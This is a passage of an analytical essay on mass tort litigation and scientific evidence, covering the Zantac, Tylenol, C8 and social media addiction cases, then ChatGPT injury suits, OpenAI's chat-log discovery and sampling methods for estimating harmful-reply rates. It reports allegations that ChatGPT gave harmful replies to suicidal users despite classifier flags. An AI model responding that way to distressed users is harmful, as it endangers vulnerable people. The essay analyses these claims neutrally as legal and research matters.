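*In re Zantac (Ranitidine) Litigation* (LeGrow, 2025), a Delaware Supreme Court opinion, describes the tests that raised an alarm about the heartburn drug Zantac in September 2019. The drug, whose active ingredient is ranitidine, had been on sale since 1983. Valisure, an online pharmacy that tests drugs, reported more than 3 million nanograms of NDMA, a probable carcinogen, in a single tablet, when the FDA's daily limit was 96. But Valisure had heated the tablets to 266°F, and it found no NDMA when it tested them at body temperature. In an artificial stomach, it found more than 300,000 nanograms after adding a nearly lethal amount of salt.

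The FDA's own tests found far less NDMA, but some pills exceeded the limit, and in April 2020 the agency asked manufacturers to withdraw ranitidine. The recall prompted ten studies of cancer in people who had taken the drug. None of this research depended on the plaintiffs or the defendants.

In December 2022 Judge Robin Rosenberg, who ran the federal MDL in the Southern District of Florida, excluded the plaintiffs' experts on general causation (*Omnibus Order on All Pending Daubert Motions and Defendants' Summary Judgment Motion*). She noted that no published study had concluded that ranitidine causes cancer. The experts had relied mostly on studies of NDMA from other sources, such as processed meat and the air in rubber factories. Rosenberg considered studies of ranitidine itself more useful because they cover whatever dose of NDMA patients received, without anyone having to estimate how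 much formed in the pills.

The MDL plaintiffs' lawyers had already dropped five of the ten cancers they started with. Many of the people with those cancers sued again in Delaware state court, where nearly 75,000 plaintiffs filed claims. By the companies' count, almost 80% of these plaintiffs had first registered in the federal MDL, and almost 90% had one of the dropped cancers.

The new plaintiffs had new experts but much the same kind of evidence, and this time the court allowed it. Legal Newsline's *Del. judge departs from federal ruling* (2024) reported that in May 2024 Judge Vivian Medinilla refused to exclude any of the experts because she did not think a judge should referee their technical disagreements. By then, an Illinois jury had rejected the first Zantac claim to reach trial.

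That October GSK, which developed the drug, agreed to pay up to $2.2 billion to settle about 80,000 claims, an average of at most $27,500 each, without admitting liability (Fortune, 2024). No new study had suggested that Zantac was more dangerous than it had looked in 2022. The main change was that tens of thousands of cases could now go to juries.

In July 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Medinilla. LeGrow wrote that judges should not start with a preference for admitting expert testimony, and that studies of NDMA could support a conclusion about Zantac only if the experts reliably connected the two exposures. A second trial judge, Francis Jones, dismissed the remaining Delaware cases in April 2026 and refused the plaintiffs what he called "a mulligan," according to Bloomberg Government's *Zantac Suits Tossed by Delaware Judge for Flawed Cancer Link* (2026). Verus' *The Latest Updates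 on Zantac & Ranitidine Litigation* puts the number of those cases at more than 80,000. Some firms had settled with GSK nine months before the reversal, so their clients could be paid for claims that would otherwise have failed.

Florida's state courts agreed with Rosenberg. On July 10, 2026, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of all four experts in a prostate cancer case, according to King & Spalding (2026), which represents one of the manufacturers. Rosenberg's own ruling was appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, which heard arguments in October 2025 and had not ruled as of January 20, 2026.

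### Acetaminophen

Families suing over acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, claim that taking it during pregnancy caused their children's autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The suits began several months after a group of scientists published a 2021 statement that urged pregnant women to use the drug cautiously but did not conclude that it causes either condition. Other scientists worried that the statement would scare women away from treating pain and fever, which can themselves harm a fetus.

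Most studies put the risk ratio between 1 and 2, and a combined analysis of six of them found 1.19 for autism. Even if acetaminophen caused that whole increase, it would account for only about 16% of the autism cases among exposed children (0.19 ÷ 1.19). A family that proved general causation would still have trouble showing that the drug caused their own child's autism.

The increase may also have nothing to do with the drug. Autism and ADHD run in families, and mothers who carry some of the genes involved might take more painkillers. Researchers can test this by comparing siblings whose mother took acetaminophen in only one of the pregnancies. A 2013 study found that a link with ADHD symptoms remained among siblings. A 2021 study of the same population looked at ADHD diagnoses instead and found that the link disappeared among siblings.

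In December 2023 Judge Denise Cote, who ran the federal MDL, excluded all five of the plaintiffs' experts, ending about 550 cases. The most important was Andrea Baccarelli, the dean of Harvard's public health school, who had analyzed autism, ADHD and related symptoms together. Cote thought combining them hid how weak the evidence was on each condition, and that Baccarelli had cherry-picked from the research on genetics.

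On July 13, 2026, the federal Second Circuit reinstated the testimony of Baccarelli and two other experts in a decision FindLaw publishes as *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co*. The judges found that epidemiologists often analyze related conditions together, and that Baccarelli had given a scientific reason for discounting the sibling studies, which can understate a real effect. The judges thought Cote had decided a scientific dispute that the jury should have decided. But they agreed with her decision to exclude two more experts. One had not properly weighed the evidence under his own method, and the other had not explained why the risk would rise after 28 days of use.

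The judges said they were not deciding whether acetaminophen causes autism or ADHD. They also noted that researchers had published many relevant studies since Cote's ruling (JURIST, *US appeals court reverses dismissal of Tylenol cases*, 2026). The largest, by Ahlqvist and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2024, covered about 2.5 million Swedish children. It found a 5% higher risk of autism after exposure in the whole group but no increase when it compared siblings. The jury may therefore hear much stronger evidence against a link than existed when the suits began.

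The Second Circuit refused in October to rehear the Tylenol autism suits, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*. Alexander (2026), in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, argues that the court weakened the 2023 amendment by asking whether an expert's method is generally accepted and paying too little attention to how the expert applied it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes the decision as an attempt at a middle ground. Alexander's criticism seems overstated, because the court upheld two exclusions for poor application. But the court did give experts more room to interpret conflicting studies than the Delaware Supreme Court had.

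Some of the difference comes from the science. Many studies of acetaminophen itself had found an association, and the experts disagreed about what explained it, while the Zantac plaintiffs had to make their case despite the studies of Zantac itself. But the courts also differ about how much scientific disagreement a judge should resolve, so the same expert could plausibly be allowed to testify to a jury in New York but not in Florida. Two weeks after the acetaminophen decision, the Eleventh Circuit (2026), which covers Florida, upheld the exclusion of experts who blamed Lockheed Martin's toxic waste for neurological injuries.

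Expert evidence can influence policy before any jury hears it. In August 2025, while Cote's ruling excluding his testimony still stood, Baccarelli and three colleagues published a review linking acetaminophen with developmental disorders. They disclosed his paid work for the plaintiffs. The White House cited the review the next month, when President Trump told pregnant women to avoid Tylenol. The FDA began changing the drug's label but told doctors that nobody had established a causal relationship.

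### What separated the informative cases

| Litigation | Main evidence | Who controlled it | Result | When companies agreed to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C8 | Survey and follow-up of a whole community | Scientists chosen by both sides | Probable links with six conditions | Injury claims: after the findings |
| Breast implants | Review of published studies | Scientists chosen by the judge | No convincing link with autoimmune disease | Before the findings |
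| Silica | Diagnoses made for lawsuits | Plaintiffs' lawyers and screening companies | Most diagnoses unreliable | No global settlement |
| Zantac | Ten studies after the recall | Outside researchers | No established link with cancer | GSK: after the studies |
| Acetaminophen | Studies of mothers and children | Outside researchers | Still disputed | No global settlement |

Of these cases, only the C8 litigation produced substantial new knowledge about whether a product causes disease. DuPont's money did not compromise the research, because the company could not choose the scientists alone or ignore findings it disliked. Including people who had not sued mattered at least as much. A neutral panel that examined only the 3,550 plaintiffs could have confirmed their cancers without learning whether cancer was more common among people who drank more C8. Blood tests also let the researchers measure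 exposure without relying on anyone's memory. Chat logs might do the same for a panel on chatbots.

Neutral scientists are less useful if they report after the parties have made a deal. Pointer appointed his panel two years after the $4.25 billion agreement, and it reported after Dow Corning had agreed to its new plan. Earlier evidence would not necessarily have prevented a settlement, since GSK settled when ten studies were already available. GSK was paying to avoid tens of thousands of trials, and how much a company will pay for that depends on what judges let juries hear as well as on what scientists have found.

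The C8 arrangement is hard to copy. In 2020 Bayer proposed that five scientists decide whether its weedkiller Roundup causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Their answer would have bound both the company and users who became ill later. Judge Vince Chhabria doubited that a court could take the question away from juries, and asked why people who were still healthy should be bound by one panel's answer if the science changed. Bayer and the plaintiffs' lawyers withdrew the plan. The C8 class had accepted a similar risk, but its members lived in a few known water districts and got a health survey and cleaner water in return.

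Mass litigation can also be slow. The C8 panel finished more than seven years after the court approved the settlement, and people with cancer could not sue over their illness until the panel gave its answer.

### Whether these cases are typical

These cases are a biased sample. C8 is famous partly because the panel found evidence of harm, and a panel that cleared the chemical might have attracted little attention. Defense lawyers have repeated the silica and breast implant stories for decades because those stories make plaintiffs' lawyers look bad. Including asbestos would make litigation's record look better, since asbestos lawsuits helped expose a danger that had killed many thousands of workers.

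The maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, won nearly all the lawsuits that blamed the drug for birth defects, and later research supported those results. The company had stopped selling it in 1983 anyway, largely because of the cost of litigation.

A less obvious bias is that a case can go on such a list only if scientists eventually studied the product well enough to determine whether it caused the harm. When the parties settle quickly and nobody does the research, no one can say whether the settlement was justified. Such cases may be much more common than cases like C8 or breast implants.

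The comparison also can't show which feature mattered most, because the C8 case had several advantages at once. A community survey might have worked nearly as well under a less neutral panel, or the agreement to accept either answer may have been essential.

Selection bias matters much less for a claim about what is possible. Whatever the reason for choosing them as an example, the implant cases prove that companies can agree to pay billions without good evidence that their product caused the diseases at issue. To learn how often this happens, researchers would have to take every MDL over a disputed disease from a given period and ask scientists who didn't know how the cases ended to judge whether the product caused the disease.

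## The social media addiction cases as the closest precedent

The AI suits are closer to the claims that Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat addicted children than to the drug and chemical cases. In both sets of cases, plaintiffs blame design features that keep people using a product, such as endless feeds or a chatbot's memory of intimate details. They allege mental injuries, including depression, self-harm and suicide, and many of the people injured were under 18.

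Some of the lawyers are the same too. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which helped file seven of the first eight ChatGPT cases, became known for suing social media companies. Rachel Lanier, one of the four co-lead counsel in the ChatGPT cases, is at the Lanier Law Firm, which represented the plaintiff in the first social media trial in Los Angeles.

The social media cases also run in both federal and California courts. In October 2022 the Panel created MDL 3047 and assigned it to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. It covers four rival companies, an arrangement that the spinal implant patients later requested and were denied. By early 2026 it held more than 2,000 cases. California's state cases went to a coordinated proceeding under Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles. The federal plaintiffs include injured individuals, school districts and state attorneys general. Gonzalez Rogers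 put their claims on separate tracks, as she explained in a ruling published by FindLaw.

### Rulings that let the claims go ahead

In October 2023 Kuhl ruled that the platforms were not products and dismissed the strict product liability claims. But she let the plaintiffs argue that the companies had been negligent in designing and running the platforms.

A month later, Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the features individually. She let plaintiffs challenge weak parental controls, poor age checks, filters that alter people's faces, and obstacles to deleting an account. She held that Section 230 barred design claims over the endless feed, the recommendation algorithms, and the lack of default limits on how long or how late children could use the platforms. Plaintiffs could still argue that the companies should have warned people about those features. In October 2024, she also let most of the states'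 claims against Meta proceed.

Kuhl's ruling could help the ChatGPT plaintiffs even if a judge decides that ChatGPT is a service, because the first Los Angeles jury found for the plaintiff on negligence alone. But another California judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta earlier in 2023, so the appeals courts may have to settle the point.

### Two verdicts in two days

The plaintiff in the first Los Angeles trial was a 20-year-old Californian known in court as K.G.M. She said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that the platforms contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts. Snap and TikTok settled with her confidentially in January 2026, shortly before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

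On March 25, 2026, the jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn her. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. On June 9 Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). She also denied both companies a new trial (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Meta appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, July 10, 2026).

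The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. According to PYMNTS (2026), the jury found that Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms and had not done enough to prevent child sexual exploitation. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) treated the two verdicts as a single victory over companies that "addict and harm children." Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), which criticizes both verdicts, also groups them under addiction, even though New Mexico's was a consumer protection case rather than an injury case.

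A judge heard the second phase of the New Mexico case without a jury in May. On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to put $567 million into a five-year fund to repair the harm, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). He refused the state's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms. The New Mexico Department of Justice has since asked state legislators to make age verification mandatory and has offered the verdict as a "blueprint" for other states. The jury's main findings, on deception and exploitation, do not show whether age verification would protect children.

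### The school district case and later trials

The first federal test trial was supposed to begin in June 2026. The plaintiff was the Breathitt County School District in Kentucky, which wanted the companies to pay for dealing with students' mental health problems. The companies settled in May, so no jury heard the case.

The defendants had reportedly picked this case, which makes the settlement harder to interpret than General Motors' settlements over ignition switches. A company that settles a case it picked gives up one of its better chances to win. After the March verdicts, the social media companies may have decided that any trial was too risky, or they may have settled because they could do so cheaply with one rural school district. The more than a thousand other districts that have sued can't infer much from the deal about the strength of their own claims.

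The next federal trial, involving California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, began on August 18 and ended in a settlement eight days later. In Los Angeles, jury selection began on October 28 for a trial of two more people's claims against Meta and Snap. According to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*, the plaintiffs sued in 2023 over features such as endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, Snapchat's count of the consecutive days on which two friends have exchanged messages.

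### The settlement between Meta and the states

Published totals for the August settlement differ, mostly because reporters counted different things. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports $12 billion in guaranteed payments and roughly $5 billion in conditional ones, with a maximum of $17.1 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* puts the maximum at $17.2 billion. The $18 billion in the headline of JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) covers more than one settlement. Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion on the same day, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture*. News From The States reports $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional, which also add up to $18 billion and so probably include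 the Texas deal.

The number of states varies for similar reasons. Thirty-three states brought the federal case in October 2023. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), from state attorneys general and Meta, names 29 states as plaintiffs, only four of which were in the August trial. States that had not joined the federal case could also take part in the settlement. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, but not Florida, New Mexico or Texas.

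The states had accused Meta of misleading the public about the dangers of its platforms and of collecting data from children under 13. Meta denied this and admitted no wrongdoing. The states gave up their claims in return for the money and the changes to Meta's platforms. The settlement did not affect claims by individuals and school districts. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to stop the flood of those lawsuits and would not succeed.

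The main limits apply to everyone under 18 by default, and only a parent can lift them. Some become stricter if Meta's rivals accept similar terms:

| Term | Now | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time on Facebook and Instagram combined | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payments, excluding Texas | About $12 billion | Up to about $17 billion |

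According to Bansal and Hendrix, the rivals are TikTok, YouTube and Snap, although several other accounts mention only TikTok and YouTube. The rivals would have to take on comparable payments and restrictions. Meta may consider the additional $5 billion a fair price for having its competitors restricted too, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram could otherwise open TikTok. The arrangement also gives the states a strong financial reason to pursue the rivals. California, for example, would receive $2.1 billion if the rivals agree, compared with $1.5 billion if they refuse.

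Other terms apply regardless of what anyone else does. Meta must silence notifications to teenagers at night and during school hours, hide like counts by default and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must also offer teenagers a feed without algorithmic personalization and answer 90% of their reports of potentially harmful content within six hours. Most of these obligations last ten years.

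Within a year, Meta must also be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a specified accuracy. For comparison, a Utah law would require 95% accuracy overall, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, but a court has blocked the law while a legal challenge continues. The settlement protects Meta from some of the legal risk of checking ages, but ComplexDiscovery points out that a rival copying the system could not rely on the same protection.

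An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. The auditor can interview employees, examine internal documents and raw data, and take concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. JURIST reports that the public will get summaries of the findings. The states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, and Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public is therefore unlikely to see the data.

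Neither the joint motion nor California's summary of the terms mentions a study of how many teenagers the platforms have harmed, or any right for outside scientists to use Meta's data. The C8 health survey cost about $70 million, well under 1% of Meta's guaranteed payments. The states can spend their money on things like after-school programs and mental health services, which may help teenagers but won't show whether Instagram made them ill.

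### How much the settlement proves

Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment on August 26, the same day she received it. Under the standard the parties cited, she had to consider whether the deal was fair, reasonable and consistent with the law. She did not have to find that a two-hour limit prevents depression, and the joint motion offered no evidence that it does.

In 2023, the judge had ruled that Section 230 barred plaintiffs from using design claims to demand default limits much like the settlement's two most prominent restrictions, on total time and night use. Meta could still agree to such limits. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's massive settlement with state attorneys general* reports a similar First Amendment criticism, that the deal contains changes "the government could never legislate." Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a child advocacy group, argued instead that by asking the court to approve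 the terms, Meta had admitted that states can regulate platform design. Hinkle's argument goes too far, because a company can agree to do things that no court or legislature could force it to do.

It is also unclear how much the earlier verdicts contributed. Torrez told Fortune (2026) that New Mexico's fight had led to the national settlement. That is plausible, because Meta settled less than three weeks after the New Mexico judgment reached $942 million. But the joint motion describes more than two years of negotiations with lawyers and technical experts, so the talks began well before either jury heard any evidence. The Oakland trial had also just started and was expected to last through October, with former employees testifying in public.

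Critics think the settlement does not change the most important design features. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, noted that it does not address endless scrolling. Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, one of the organizations suing OpenAI, said it relies too heavily on parents and too little on changing the default algorithms. Her organization may therefore ask for changes to ChatGPT that go beyond time limits and parental controls.

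### The evidence on causation

In Los Angeles, Judge Kuhl applied California's rules rather than Federal Rule 702 and let most of the plaintiffs' causation experts testify. Anna Lembke, an addiction psychiatrist at Stanford, told jurors that social media can be addictive. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s problems came from a difficult home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause.

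The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her injuries. In California, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The jurors could have thought her family troubles mattered more than Instagram and still have found for her. Their verdict is therefore compatible with a wide range of beliefs about how harmful the platforms are, even for her.

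The research outside the courtroom is mixed. A 2023 advisory from the U.S. Surgeon General cited a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which those who used social media for more than three hours a day had about twice the risk of poor mental health. If social media caused that entire difference, it would account for about half of the cases among heavy users. A plaintiff who relied on the rates alone would then be at the threshold for winning. But some of the causation probably runs the other way, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

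Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,700 Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. That group became happier by about 0.09 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of the typical difference between people. Because the participants were adults and the deactivation was short, the study can't rule out serious harm to a minority of children who use the platforms for years.

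*Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a review of the field by a National Academies committee, concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. A platform could still injure many individuals without changing the average much, especially if it helps others. K.G.M. may have been one of those injured, but a jury that hears one person's story has little basis for judging how common such injuries are.

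EPIC, a privacy organization, notes that the states' case against Meta relied heavily on the company's internal research and messages. Such documents can be strong evidence that Meta knew about a risk and misled people about it, even if scientists still disagree about the size of the risk.

### No verdict or settlement estimated a harm rate

The published terms and verdicts contain no estimate of how many young people the platforms injured. The Los Angeles jury considered only one user's case. The main American psychiatric manual doesn't list "social media addiction" as a diagnosis, so any count would depend heavily on where researchers drew the line between addiction and ordinary overuse.

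The $375 million penalty in New Mexico implies at least 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law, which allows up to $5,000 for each. The number of violations doesn't measure injuries, because one misleading statement about safety could have affected thousands of children or none.

The payments are not even roughly proportional to the harm in each state. New Mexico won $942 million, or about $440 per resident. California will receive between $38 and $53 per resident, although its teenagers use the same platforms. The two states brought somewhat different claims, and a state that wins at trial usually gets more than one that settles. These are good reasons for the sums to differ, but they are unrelated to how many children in each state became ill.

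The auditor may eventually produce useful numbers on compliance, such as how often Meta mistakes a 12-year-old for an adult. To learn whether the restrictions improve health, researchers would also need to know how teenagers were doing before and after the restrictions, and how they would have done without them. Meta could have made this much easier by introducing the two-hour limit in randomly chosen states first.

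### How the AI cases differ

A plaintiff suing over ChatGPT can usually show the jury the conversation that allegedly caused the harm. K.G.M. could prove she spent many hours on Instagram, but it would have been hard to identify the video or notification that made her worse. Because of Section 230, Judge Kuhl also told the jurors to disregard the content K.G.M. saw. A jury in an AI case is much more likely to read the chatbot's replies, since the company's own model wrote them.

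Transcripts do not always favor the plaintiff. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. A transcript also cannot establish what the user would have done without the chatbot. A horrifying exchange can make a rare failure seem common, since the jury doesn't see the conversations in which other distressed users received good answers. OpenAI could in principle search its records for those conversations to help estimate how often ChatGPT fails distressed users, which the lawsuits don't show, but the search would raise serious privacy concerns.

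There are also far fewer AI cases. Lawyers in San Francisco spoke of perhaps 50 suits, compared with thousands against the social media companies. OpenAI could settle 50 cases one at a time, as Character.AI did with most of its cases. If it went to trial, six verdicts would cover more than a tenth of the claims. That would make them a better guide to the remaining cases, but not to the harms of people who never sued.

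Many of the people in the AI cases were adults. The Meta settlement relies on age checks and parents, so its nighttime block, which a parent can lift, would not have protected a 48-year-old. Restrictions on adults would also be harder to defend politically and under the First Amendment. The AI suits over violence involve victims who may never have used the product.

The injuries pose different statistical problems. Nearly one in five American adolescents has a major depressive episode in a given year. If social media caused a tenth of those episodes, it would be doing enormous damage, yet it would be very hard to prove that it caused a particular plaintiff's depression. Psychosis is much rarer, so only a very large study could detect even a big relative increase among chatbot users. Studies of breast implants and scleroderma faced the same problem.

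Researchers have also had less time to study chatbots than social media, which they have studied for more than a decade and whose basic features have lasted for years. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model behind most of the first ChatGPT suits, in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Scientists studying its effects on people will have to work mainly from old records, and their findings may not apply to newer models.

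Finally, the defendants have very different amounts of money. Meta's guaranteed payments will average about $1.2 billion a year, less than 1% of its annual revenue, and it can afford an auditor for a decade. The winning bid for Character.AI's entire platform was just over $32 million. A company in that position cannot finance a settlement like Meta's or pay for a long study of its users.

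## What company records opened by lawsuits reveal

An injured user or a grieving family can often read the chatbot conversation because it is still in the user's account. But plaintiffs have to use discovery to get the company records that could show whether the replies were a rare failure, whether staff had seen the problem before, and what they did about it.

| Record | What it can help prove | Main weakness |
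|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | What the user and the chatbot wrote, and when | Silent on what the user would have done without the chatbot |
| Safety classifier scores | The company's software detected a danger | Many high scores are false alarms |
| Internal tests | The company knew about a failure before the injury | Test prompts may differ from real use |
| Launch decisions | Managers shortened or overrode safety work | The shortcut may not have caused this injury |
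| Incident reports | Other users had complained of similar harm | Most harmed users may never complain |
| Model versions | Which model the user talked to, and whether a safer one existed | Behavior also depends on settings outside the model |

A safety classifier is software that scores messages for signs of a problem such as self-harm. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's classifier flagged 377 of his messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If the company's records confirm this, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen his suicide. But a jury would also need to know how many other users get such scores, because a company that stopped every flagged conversation might cut off many people who were in no danger.

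Retired models can be hard to test. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but it may still have the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Experts could rerun a conversation 1,000 times if they had the weights, the hidden instructions, the user's stored memories and the settings from that day. A harmful reply that appeared in 700 of the runs would look like a design problem, while one that appeared in only 2 would look like bad luck. If the company has kept only the transcripts and old test results, experts can't run this test.

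When a party in federal court loses electronic evidence it should have kept, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side's case. The judge can tell jurors to presume the lost evidence was unfavorable to that party only after finding that it intended to keep the evidence from its opponent. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

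### The order for 20 million conversations

The most detailed public record of a fight over chatbot logs comes from copyright litigation against OpenAI. In April 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation combined twelve lawsuits against the company into MDL 3143 because the cases would need much of the same evidence about how it trained its models. Most of the plaintiffs objected. Judge Sidney Stein oversees the MDL in New York, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles most of the discovery disputes.

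The New York Times and other news publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it compresses old conversations for storage, which leaves only a few details, such as the date, searchable. It would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentioned the Times, so the two sides agreed to use a sample.

The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI gave them a list of basic information about its stored conversations, and they picked nearly 20 million entries, trying to make the sample as representative as possible. They needed a large sample because they expected only 1 to 6 of every 100,000 conversations to contain relevant material, which would mean 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations in 20 million.

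Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025) calls the sample of OpenAI's logs a 1% sample, but OpenAI had tens of billions of logs, so the true share is about 0.1% or less. The law firm says the sample covers December 2022 through November 2024 and excludes deleted chats, temporary chats and business accounts.

The next dispute was over who would search the sample. OpenAI offered to search for matching strings of words and hand over only the conversations that contained them. For everything else, it proposed using classifiers to describe how people use ChatGPT without letting the publishers read what they wrote. It argued that removing names and phone numbers does not make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. It also cited AOL's 2006 release of supposedly anonymous search records, from which two Times reporters identified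 one of the users.

News Plaintiffs (2025), as the publishers call themselves in court, dismissed the privacy argument as a pretext. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She reasoned that even conversations without news content were relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defense depends partly on what people do with ChatGPT. Stein upheld her orders in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the logs. The sample's small size, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order counted in favor of production.

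An injury plaintiff could not fully rely on this ruling. In a 2021 case about the weight-loss app Noom, another judge in the same court refused to let plaintiffs read every customer chat and ordered a keyword search instead. Wang found that case different because all of the ChatGPT logs were relevant to OpenAI's defense. If OpenAI tells a jury that ChatGPT rarely responds badly to suicidal users, plaintiffs will have a similar argument for seeing ordinary conversations as well as the ones that went badly.

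### Deletions, redactions and later orders

*Order* (Wang, 2025), issued in May 2025, required OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. The parties agreed to end most of this obligation that autumn.

In a July 2026 brief asking for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs, including more than a million that the publishers had selected for the sample. OpenAI replaced those and another 731,402 that it said it could not process. The publishers say the replacements make up 10% of the sample, and their expert believes they left too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up news online.

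OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made 19 billion redactions, more than 1,000 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable." The company produced a more readable version on January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Logs from before a fix matter in injury cases too, because tests run after a safety fix reveal little about the product that earlier users had. But OpenAI had described the extra logs as unrepresentative, and if that is right, they could be a worse guide to the overall rate than a much smaller random sample.

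The same order covered parts of the journal kept by OpenAI's president. Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al* lists earlier orders to produce executives' social media messages and in-house lawyers' communications about deleted training data. But in January 2026, Wang rejected most of a group of requests to expand discovery.

The sanctions brief centers on an OpenAI employee's second deposition, in April 2026. The publishers say he admitted that OpenAI already had tools for searching logs, along with 78 million conversations from which it had removed personal details by June 2023. They also say OpenAI had tested how often its models reproduced copyrighted text, in an internal program called Project Giraffe. OpenAI had told the court in sworn statements that it would need to build a costly new system to search a large set of logs.

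OpenAI denies misconduct. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case," according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the publishers' sanctions motion is based on routine discovery practices. The publishers' evidence has also had problems, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, which says they withdrew a key study after OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

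*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies. Few injured people could afford that alone, but the ChatGPT injury plaintiffs can share costs across their grouped cases.

### Sampling conversations for harmful replies

A similar sample could estimate how often ChatGPT responds harmfully. Suppose it happens in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. With a random sample, the margin of error depends almost entirely on how many harmful conversations turn up. To get within 10% of the true rate, with 95% confidence:

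harmful conversations needed = (1.96 ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 384

total conversations needed = 384 × 10,000 = 3.84 million

| Goal | Harmful conversations expected | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one | 3 | 30,000 |
| Estimate within 20% | 96 | 960,000 |
| Estimate within 10% | 384 | 3.84 million |
| Estimate within about 4% | 2,000 | 20 million |

Twenty million conversations would therefore be more than enough, if someone could find the harmful ones. Even 3.84 million are too many for people to read, so a classifier would have to screen them first. If it caught 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the others, people would have to check about 4,200, of which roughly 346 would be harmful. A team of clinicians could review that many, if they could agree on what counts as harmful.

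The roughly 38 conversations that the classifier missed would be much harder to find, because they would be scattered among 3.8 million unflagged ones. Reviewers could improve their chances by reading more of the conversations with borderline scores, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If OpenAI searched the conversations itself and turned over only the ones it found, outsiders could not check what it had missed.

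Missing conversations would be a bigger source of error than chance. Suppose the rate of harmful replies in the surviving logs was 1 per 10,000, but users had deleted 5% of all conversations, and harmful replies were ten times as common in those. The true rate would be 1.45 per 10,000. A sample of 20 million from the surviving logs would have a very narrow margin of error, but its estimate would still be too low. People may well be more likely to delete a conversation about suicide than one about a recipe.

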